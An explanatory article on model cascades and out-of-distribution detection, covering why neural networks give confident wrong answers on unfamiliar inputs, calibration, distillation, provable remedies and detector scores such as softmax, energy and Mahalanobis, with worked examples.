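# Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a cheap model can know when to escalate

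## How does a cheap model decide when to escalate, and what counts as an unfamiliar input?

A model cascade is a chain of AI models in which a small, cheap model receives every input first and either answers it or passes it to a larger, more expensive one. Engineers call this escalation, or deferral. Cascades save money because many inputs are easy and the price gap between models is wide. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades for marking pupils' maths explanations at Khan Academy, an education non-profit, and put the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly ten times that of the smaller GPT-5.4-nano per token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a cheaper model runs the whole task and calls the company's larger Claude Opus for advice when it reaches a decision it can't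 make. Anthropic reports that with such an adviser, its small model Claude Haiku scored 41.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, up from 19.7% without one.

A cascade depends on the cheap model escalating the inputs it would otherwise get wrong. But neural networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike their training data (for some networks, confidence provably grows with distance from the data), and a cascade keeps confident answers instead of escalating them.

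### A digit missing from the training set

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Ordinary training gives a network only the right label for each image. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, instead trained the student on all of the teacher's class probabilities, which they called soft targets. A teacher shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and such ratios carry a good deal of information about how the teacher generalises. The student learns to imitate the teacher on a set of inputs called the transfer set, which needs no human labels.

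On a standard set of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when trained with soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. It still got 87% of the threes right without training on any, because the soft targets for the other digits carried some information about which of them look like a 3. Most of the errors on threes occurred because the constant that the network adds to its score for the class "3" was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 (a value they tuned on the test set) cut the errors on threes to 14.

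Iterated amplification and distillation, a proposal for training AI systems, also relies on distillation. It repeatedly compresses a slow, trusted system into a fast one, which then becomes part of the next slow system. In some versions, the fast system can refer questions it can't handle back to the slow one, which makes it a cheap model that can escalate. Whether the proposal works is debated.

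### The escalation rule

Hinton and colleagues did not report how confident the student was in its 133 errors, so this example uses made-up scores to show what a cascade would do with one such error. Suppose the student receives an image of a 3.

1. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Say the logits are 6.0 for "8", 4.0 for "3" and 1.0 for "5", with all other digits far below.
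2. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:
$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$
Here "8" gets 0.876, "3" gets 0.118 and "5" gets 0.006.
3. The class with the highest probability becomes the answer, "8", and that probability, 0.876, becomes the confidence.
4. The system compares the confidence with a threshold that somebody set beforehand, say 0.8. Since 0.876 is above it, the student's wrong answer stands and the teacher, which trained on thousands of threes, never receives the image.

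Adding the missing 3.5 to the logit for "3" changes the answer to "3", with a confidence of 0.817. The wrong answer had a higher confidence than this, and both exceed the threshold.

In general form, with $h$ the cheap model, $H$ the stronger one, $g$ the confidence score and $\tau$ the threshold:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ H(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

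This is the rule of selective classification, in which a model may abstain, except that here it calls the stronger model instead of abstaining. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea of abstaining to 1957 and the use of the highest softmax probability as the score to 2017. The score is crude, but the model already computes it with every answer.

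A language model computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary for each token of an answer, so a common confidence score is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. Providers often hide these numbers, so Burleigh had each model state, after its verdict, the probability from 0 to 100 that the verdict was correct. Token probabilities may also carry little information about whether an answer is right. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured token entropy, which is zero when all the probability falls on one token, in models of up to about a billion parameters. Entropy was practically zero for both right and wrong answers in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and test, so a threshold could not separate them. The evidence is thin, with 20 to 50 questions per combination and some accuracies below chance. One model also gave the wrong answer "D"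 with an entropy of 0.000, yet five samples on the same question came out as D, A, B, D and C, which should not happen if the model was nearly certain of one letter.

### Two ways to go wrong

Escalating an input that the cheap model would have got right wastes money and time. The cost per query is roughly $c_{\text{cheap}} + r \cdot c_{\text{strong}}$, where $r$ is the share of inputs escalated. In Burleigh's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost \$1.64 per thousand marking decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 cost \$9.49. Haiku escalated 7% of decisions, so the cascade cost about \$2.30 per thousand, 76% less than using Opus alone. GPT-5.4-nano was underconfident and escalated 47% of decisions at its best threshold, which reduced the saving to 49%.

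A missed escalation is a wrong answer that the cheap model keeps when the stronger model would have got it right. From outside, it looks like any other confident answer. Among Burleigh's three cheap models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closest to this failure. Its confidence scores took only three values over 2,100 decisions, and nearly all were close to 1. Even with a threshold of 0.99, the cascade escalated only 13% of decisions, and its agreement with human markers stayed measurably below that of the large model alone.

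Some errors fit neither category. On the 139 decisions that Haiku escalated, escalation raised agreement with the human majority (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) from 0.21 to only 0.47, so the stronger model also got many of them wrong. All of Burleigh's decisions came from four maths problems in one format, so the study is good evidence about how cascades work but almost none about unfamiliar inputs.

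### Why the average is not enough

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

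Calibration alone does not make a cascade work. Take a model that is right on 90 questions out of 100 and reports 0.90 every time. Its calibration is perfect, and no threshold is of any use, because every setting keeps all the questions or escalates all of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports real datasets on which confidence looks much the same for right and wrong answers. What the rule needs is a ranking, with wrong answers scoring below right ones. A model that reports 0.4 on everything it gets right and 0.3 on everything it gets wrong is badly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.35 would run it perfectly. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) draws the same distinction for a score that sorts errors usefully without being a probability of anything. It also follows, as Rabanser and Papernot show, that any recalibration which preserves the order of the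 scores leaves the set of accepted inputs exactly as it was, provided the threshold moves so as to accept the same share. (Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all logits by a constant; it can reorder inputs a little, with modest gains.)

Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. If answers given 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time, an operator can set the threshold without labelled data and expect it to carry over to the next task. But a model can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model reports 0.95 confidence on 1,000 queries, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar, and gets 891 of the familiar ones and 59 of the unfamiliar ones right. With 950 correct answers it is perfectly calibrated overall, but on the unfamiliar queries it is overconfident by 36 points and makes 41 of its 50 errors. A small model may also fail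 to acquire its teacher's calibration. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), compares a large teacher with its small student and concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration.

### Unfamiliar compared with what

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference when practically all of its probability lies in regions to which the reference gives practically none. A photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals. Many real changes,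 such as a new mix of customers asking slightly different questions, would not meet this strict test.

Inputs can differ from the training data along two axes, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class for which the model has no label, as when a driving system with no label for bicycles encounters one. Under covariate shift, the model has the right label but the input looks different, as when the same system drives at night. The cheap model must escalate the bicycle because every answer it can give is wrong, though escalating helps only if the stronger model has the label. It may well classify a car at night correctly, in which case escalating is wasted. The image-classification literature mostly reserves "OOD" for new classes, so a blurry dog counts as in-distribution. A wider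 sense that includes covariate shift is more useful for a cascade, because blur causes errors too. Hinton's threes don't fit neatly into either category, because the student had an output for "3" but no examples of one.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects (apples, bottles) as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers and texture patterns as far OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near OOD as a new class alone, and far OOD as a new class with a marked change of appearance. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the unfamiliar datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how poorly detectors performed on them. On that benchmark, it is therefore partly true by construction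 that detectors do worse on near OOD.

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), and how far, depends on the model's training set. A handwritten 7 is far OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier but ordinary for a digit reader. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are each used as a near-OOD set for models trained on the other.

It is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the web. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives three reasons: developers keep the training data private, the data are so broad that it is difficult to find anything outside them, and training has several phases that use different data, so it is unclear which distribution is the reference. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids these problems by training a model from scratch, character by character, on short stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no misspellings. It then adds one typo to each of a chosen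 share of the words, and those typos are new to the model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a given question is new to a commercial chatbot, so researchers use rare topics or unusually hard tasks instead. These may be unfamiliar to the model or merely difficult.

### Measuring how well a score separates

Two measures recur in this field, and a made-up example shows how they work. A cheap model has answered 25 inputs with these confidences:

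| Inputs | Confidence | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 familiar | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.50 | the one at 0.50 |
| 5 unfamiliar | 0.96, 0.88, 0.72, 0.60, 0.40 | all but the one at 0.96 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar inputs form 100 pairs. The unfamiliar input at 0.96 has 3 familiar inputs above it, and the other four have 10, 18, 19 and 20. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 70 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.70.

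FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) measures errors at a single threshold. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses it to mean the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. Accepting 19 of the 20 familiar inputs puts the threshold at 0.70. Three of the five unfamiliar inputs score at least 0.70, so FPR@95 is 60%. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Here the threshold must catch all five unfamiliar inputs, which also flags 17 of the 20 familiar ones, so FPR@95 is 85%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

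Both numbers measure how well the scores spot unfamiliar inputs, but a cascade needs to spot wrong answers. AUROC can measure that too, as the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one. The table has 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and 90 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, so the same scores on the same inputs give 0.90 for spotting errors and 0.70 for spotting unfamiliarity. Burleigh's figures for spotting errors are 0.857 for Haiku, 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.678 for Flash-Lite. On the tenth of decisions where the three human markers disagreed, Haiku fell to 0.620 and Flash-Lite to 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, though the "right" answer is in doubt for those decisions.

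Even 0.90 leaves a difficult choice of threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the model in the table escalates three inputs, all of which it got wrong, but keeps two wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, with confidences of 0.88 and 0.72. Raising the threshold to 0.90 catches those two as well, but escalates fifteen inputs in total, ten of which the model got right.

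## Why do neural networks give confident answers to inputs unlike their training data?

Ordinary training teaches a classifier the boundaries between known classes, but not where those classes end, because the training data contains no examples of anything else. The softmax function also has to divide 100% of the probability among the known classes, whatever the input. The network therefore assigns an input to a known class even if it belongs to none of them, and it will usually be confident if the input is far from the boundary. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

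### Images evolved to fool a network

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave the best-known early demonstration of confident errors on unfamiliar inputs. They used existing versions of LeNet, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They ran an evolutionary algorithm against each network. The algorithm mutated images and kept a new image if the network scored it higher for some class than the best image found so far for that class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images for all ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits.

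ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm mutated pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. The researchers then had a small network compute each pixel's color from its coordinates, which tends to produce regular, repeating patterns. With this method, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

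The images suggest that the network responded to the features that distinguish a class from the others, whether or not the image looked like the whole object. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that a classifier estimates $p(y|x)$, the probability of a label given the input, and so divides the entire input space among its classes. The region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. A model that also estimated $p(x)$, how likely the input itself is, could lower its confidence when $p(x)$ was low.

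GoogLeNet, a more accurate network than AlexNet, gave the same label as AlexNet to only 17.3% of the images evolved to fool AlexNet. A second network could therefore help catch such mistakes, but a cascade consults it only when the first network is unsure.

These images came from a deliberate search for failures, so they prove that confident errors exist but don't show how common they are. In a less adversarial setting, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on softmax probability helped somewhat in rejecting objects of unknown classes, but it did not solve the problem of fooling images.

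### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the design of a large family of networks causes this problem. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The argument has four steps.

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network computes one affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a matrix with one row per class. The network therefore cuts the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions (polytopes), each with its own $V$ and $a$.
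2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and return to it later, and there are finitely many of them. After some last crossing the ray stays in a single region forever.
3. In that region, the logit of class $k$ exceeds the logit of class $l$ by
$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$
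where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. For the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, the lead over every other class grows without limit.
4. The confidence in class $k$ is $1/(1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\text{lead over } l})$, which tends to 1.

For example, suppose a two-class network takes a single number $x$ as input, its training data lie between $-1$ and $1$, and its logit for class A exceeds its logit for class B by $3x$. At $x = 1$, the edge of the data, its confidence in A is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.953. At $x = 3$, where it has no training data, its confidence is about 0.9999. Temperature scaling doesn't fix this. Dividing the logits by 3 lowers the two figures to 0.731 and 0.953, but the network is still more confident on the unfamiliar input.

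The theorem requires piecewise affine activation functions, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, and a linear output layer. It allows convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. No two rows of $V$ may be identical in the region where the ray ends up, since two classes with the same slope would keep a constant gap. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it unless its output is constant anyway. The result holds for "almost any" starting input, which excludes exact ties. The inputs must also be able to grow without bound.

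The overconfidence comes from the shape of the function that produces the logits, which the same paper proves by contrast with a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training point, that fade with distance. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence in each of $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance at which this happens. With ten classes, a bump width parameter $\gamma$ of 1 and a total weight difference between classes of 10, the formula guarantees that every class gets a confidence between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest training point.

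### What the theorem leaves out

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After they projected the scaled images back into the permitted range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the training set. The limit on pixel values therefore does not protect against someone looking for failures.

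Most deployed models receive nothing so extreme. (A system that reads measurements is more exposed, since a weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is a thousand times too large.) More often, the unfamiliar input is an ordinary one that resembles the training data in some ways and differs in others. The same paper measured the average confidence of normally trained networks on several kinds of images:

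| Trained on | Own test images | Related images | Unrelated images | Blurred noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.991 | 0.821 (handwritten letters) | 0.492 (grey CIFAR-10 photos) | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.764 (CIFAR-100) | 0.800 (house numbers) | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.560 (CIFAR-10) | 0.570 (house numbers) | 0.614 | 1.000 |

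All three networks were less confident on unfamiliar images than on their own test images, except when someone had deliberately altered the images. The digit network's confidence fell as the images looked less like digits, as one would hope. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on photographs of unfamiliar objects. Its confidence of 0.764 on CIFAR-100 is also high for pictures of objects it has no label for.

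### Novel inputs that share familiar features

A simpler mechanism explains why networks mistake letters for digits, which the theorem does not explain because those letters are close to the training data. For example, the last layer of a made-up network that separates trucks from cats might receive two features, "wheels" and "fur", and compute the truck logit as 4 times "wheels" and the cat logit as 4 times "fur".

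A motorcycle has wheels and no fur, so the truck logit leads by 4, the network answers "truck" with a confidence of 0.982, and the cascade keeps that answer. Handlebars distinguish a motorcycle from a truck, but neither trucks nor cats have them, so training doesn't push the network to put weight on them. A frog has neither wheels nor fur, so both logits are zero, the confidence is 0.5, and a cascade with any sensible threshold escalates it.

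In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, that image models generally detect novelty through the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Experiments in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) fit this. With a model trained on MNIST digits, handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset were harder to detect as unfamiliar than noise was. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images were harder to detect when resized to fit than when cropped, which the paper attributes to cropping breaking up a picture's overall structure.

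Whether the network still holds the information about the handlebars matters for any remedy. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network sometimes does. Its "attenuation hypothesis" is that small weights in a trained network help to separate the known classes, but also suppress information that would separate known from unknown. A detector that used the features both before and after this weighting did worse when either kind was removed. But a network may also never have represented the new feature, in which case reweighting the last layer cannot recover it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023), on detecting anomalies, reports that methods which rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by novel features that the pretrained network does not capture well.

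### When predictions drift towards a constant guess

The most direct challenge to the view that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift towards one fixed answer, and that this answer is close to the best guess a model could make without looking at the input. They call it the optimal constant solution:

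$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \underset{f}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and the $y_i$ are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, the solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that means 10% for each, so predictions that drift towards it become less confident.

Researchers trained models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions. The image tests included CIFAR-10 with added corruptions, ImageNet classes as sketches and artistic renditions, furniture photographed in one style and drawn in another, skin lesions from patients in different countries, and blurred faces. The one text dataset was Amazon reviews from different sets of users. To score how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. A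 score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant they were perfectly separable. As this score rose, the average prediction moved closer to the constant solution, which is the single prediction that minimizes training loss when the input is ignored. The trend appeared with three different loss functions. With one of them, the model predicted a mean and a variance, and the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs. That counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the network's outputs merely shrink.

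Kang and colleagues propose a cause in the network's layers, each of which multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a constant, the bias. They found that the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along the directions to which the weights respond, while those of unfamiliar inputs increasingly fall outside them. This makes the product smaller, and the shrinkage compounds over the later layers until the biases dominate the output. When they removed the input's contribution at a late layer, the output closely matched the constant solution. They measured this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also proved a version of it for deep two-class ReLU networks trained by idealised gradient descent, a simplified setting in which the weight matrices come to respond to only a few directions. In the truck-and-cat example, the frog is the input whose features all fall outside those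 directions.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Digits altered adversarially, by a small calculated change to the pixels, produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant solution. The other exception occurred in a model that predicts age from a photograph of a face. Blurring the faces produced the usual drift, but impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) had the opposite effect, and the predicted ages rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, this is another case of the motorcycle problem, because the noise happened to contain a feature the model had learned to use.

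The evidence is also narrower than the title suggests. The paper covers covariate shift, so it does not test inputs from a new class. Each data point is the average for a whole dataset, and a falling average can hide many confident errors. To amplify the shift in the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the shifted examples that the model got wrong. Models tend to be less confident on their errors, so this selection alone could produce part of the drift.

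The constant solution can itself be confident, which is also a problem for a cascade. If 90% of the training inputs carry the same label, as might happen in a fraud detector, the constant solution gives that label a probability of 0.9. A model that reverted fully to the constant solution on unfamiliar inputs would then have a confidence of 0.9 on them, even though its predictions ignored their content, and a cascade with a threshold of 0.8 would escalate none of them.

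### Making the constant guess a cautious one

Because the model's predictions drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs, Kang and colleagues chose a training objective for which that constant leads to a sensible action. They trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier to predict the reward of each option and take the option with the highest prediction. The reward was $+1$ for a right answer, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the training data, choosing any particular class earns $(1 - 9 \times 4)/10 = -3.5$ and abstaining earns 0, so the model's fallback is to abstain.

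On four image datasets, the reward-predicting model abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier that always picked its top class almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data, and the gap between them widened as familiarity decreased. The reward-predicting model also came fairly close to an "oracle", a classifier calibrated on the unfamiliar data itself that abstained at the best threshold.

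The comparison favours the method because the standard classifier had no confidence threshold below which it abstained. Under these rewards, a calibrated model that answers with confidence $p$ earns $p - 4(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. A fairer comparison would use a standard classifier that abstains below 0.8, and the results do not show that predicting rewards beats it. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available and that they aimed to show how the choice of loss changes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

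### How both results can hold

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of moving away from the data. Hein and colleagues multiply the input by an ever larger number. Kang and colleagues rotate, blur or restyle images while keeping pixel values in a normal range, and their proof explicitly limits the size of the input. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every logit by ten. If an unfamiliar image's features have shrunk to a tenth of their usual size, the network therefore gives an unsure answer, but multiplying the pixel values by ten restores its confidence. Hein and colleagues' theorem needs only a logit gap slightly above zero, because scaling up the input widens the gap.

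The drift may also be too small to help. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above had a confidence of 0.949 on familiar images and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. The constant guess for ten balanced classes is 0.1, so confidence fell only about a fifth of the way to that level.

Inputs can also be optimised to avoid the drift, as the fooling images, the altered noise and the adversarial digits all were. Kang and colleagues suggest that optimisation aligns an input's features with the network's weights, whereas a typical unfamiliar input's features are poorly aligned with them. So when a cascade faces no adversary, the inputs most likely to cause missed escalations are those that share features with a known class, and neither paper's theory explains much about them.

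### Repairs that guarantee low confidence far away

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could prevent high confidence far from the training data, because even networks they had trained to be unsure on noise reached 99.9% confidence when the input was large enough. Two later designs are guaranteed to avoid this problem.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, add the ingredient that Nguyen and colleagues had found missing, an estimate of how likely the input is. They fit one density to the familiar data, $p(x|i)$, and another to a broad collection of other images, $p(x|o)$. Each is a mixture of Gaussians, that is, a sum of bell-shaped bumps. The final prediction for class $y$ out of $M$ classes is

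$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,i)\,p(x|i) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p(x|o)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\,p(x|o)}$$

where $p(y|x,i)$ is the network's ordinary softmax output and $\lambda$ sets how common unfamiliar inputs are assumed to be. Take ten classes, $\lambda = 1$ and a softmax output of 0.99. If the input is 100 times likelier under the familiar density, the final confidence is 0.981. If the two densities are equal it is 0.545, and if the input is 100 times likelier under the other density it is 0.109. The bumps for familiar data are narrower, so they fade faster with distance, and far from the training data the confidence must approach $1/M$. The class ranking never changes, so the model's answers stay the same.

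The formula also caps confidence throughout a neighbourhood of an input. Meinke and Hein computed such neighbourhoods around noise images and searched them for images on which a given model was more confident than on a typical familiar image. The search succeeded every time against a standard network, on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating noise from familiar images by the standard network's confidence fell from 0.968 for plain noise to zero for the images found by the search. The search never succeeded against their own model, consistent with the proof.

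Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, keep the ordinary network and add one extra class that stands for "unfamiliar". With $G(x)$ the features that enter the last layer, its logit is

$$z_{k+1}(x) = w^{\top} G(x)^2 + b$$

where the squaring applies to each feature separately and all the weights in $w$ are positive. The other logits grow in proportion to the features, while this one grows with their squares and eventually overtakes them. The earlier example shows both the repair and its limit. Keep the logits $3x$ for A and 0 for B, and add an extra logit of $x^2 - 4$. At $x = 5$ the extra class gets 99.75% of the probability, so a cascade would escalate. At $x = 3$, which is still outside the training data, A keeps 98.2%. The guarantee takes effect only beyond $x = 4$, and in a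 real network the training decides where that point lies.

The experiments show the same divide. On noise multiplied by 10,000, standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of inputs as familiar (measured by FPR@95), while Rashid and colleagues' network accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, averaged over six test sets, their network accepted 6.0% when trained on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% when trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 51.1% and 77.2% for standard networks. But a competing method with an extra class and no squared features did about as well, at 5.7% and 27.5%. The gain on realistic images therefore seems to come from the extra class, which both methods train on 300,000 other images, with the guarantee adding little.

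Meinke and Hein found a similar pattern near the training data. Among networks trained on CIFAR-100, their model detects CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.786 for a standard network and 0.816 for a network trained to be unsure on a large collection of other images.

### Transformers

The theorem mostly doesn't apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits computed after such a step stay bounded however extreme the input is, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, doesn't bound the logits this way, because it relies on statistics from the training set. A language model's input is also a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and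 tokens can't be scaled up.

Confidence can be very high even when the logits are bounded. If the largest possible gap between two logits is 10, confidence can reach 0.99995. Kang and colleagues trained small image networks with layer normalisation and found that the features still shrank on unfamiliar inputs, but their only test on text used DistilBERT, a compressed transformer, on the selected Amazon reviews. The mechanism in the motorcycle example does not require an extreme input or depend on the architecture, so a question that resembles familiar ones can still get a confident wrong answer.

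## How well do out-of-distribution detectors work?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how familiar each input is and flags inputs that score below a threshold. In a cascade, this score can replace the confidence $g(x)$ in the escalation rule. An operator can add most detectors to a cheap model without retraining it. Detectors catch inputs that clearly differ from the training data fairly well, but they miss many unfamiliar inputs that resemble it. On those inputs, newer methods improve little on using the highest softmax probability as the score.

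### Four scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability itself:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested whether the probability a classifier gives its top answer can be used to detect wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. It also warned that this score is misleading when read on its own as a confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that the score is useful for images, text and speech, and still calls it hard to beat.

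Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. *BootOOD* (2025), a paper on a later detector, describes it as the log-sum-exp of the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The two scores are related by $\log s_{\text{softmax}} = z_{\max} - s_{\text{energy}}$. The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax divides out.

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, ignores the logits and uses the features $e(x)$ that enter the last layer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give it as

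$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction in which familiar inputs seldom vary. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another a standard deviation of 0.5, a deviation of 3 in the first adds 2.25 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 1.5 in the second adds 9.

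The made-up truck-and-cat network shows how these three scores differ. Its logits are 4 times "wheels" and 4 times "fur". In this example, the two features vary independently within each class, each with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Input | Wheels, fur | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1, 0 | 0.982 | 4.02 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | 1, 0 | 0.982 | 4.02 | 0 |
| Frog | 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | −25 |
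| Truck with a cat on the bonnet | 1, 1 | 0.500 | 4.69 | −25 |

The softmax score is the same for the frog, which has no correct label, and the truck with a cat, which has two. The energy score flags only the frog, while the Mahalanobis score flags both. A cascade that used energy would therefore keep the truck with a cat, even though the network's answer is a random choice between the two labels. The motorcycle and the truck have identical features, so they get the same score in every column.

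*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which keeps the softmax probability but changes how the network computes it.

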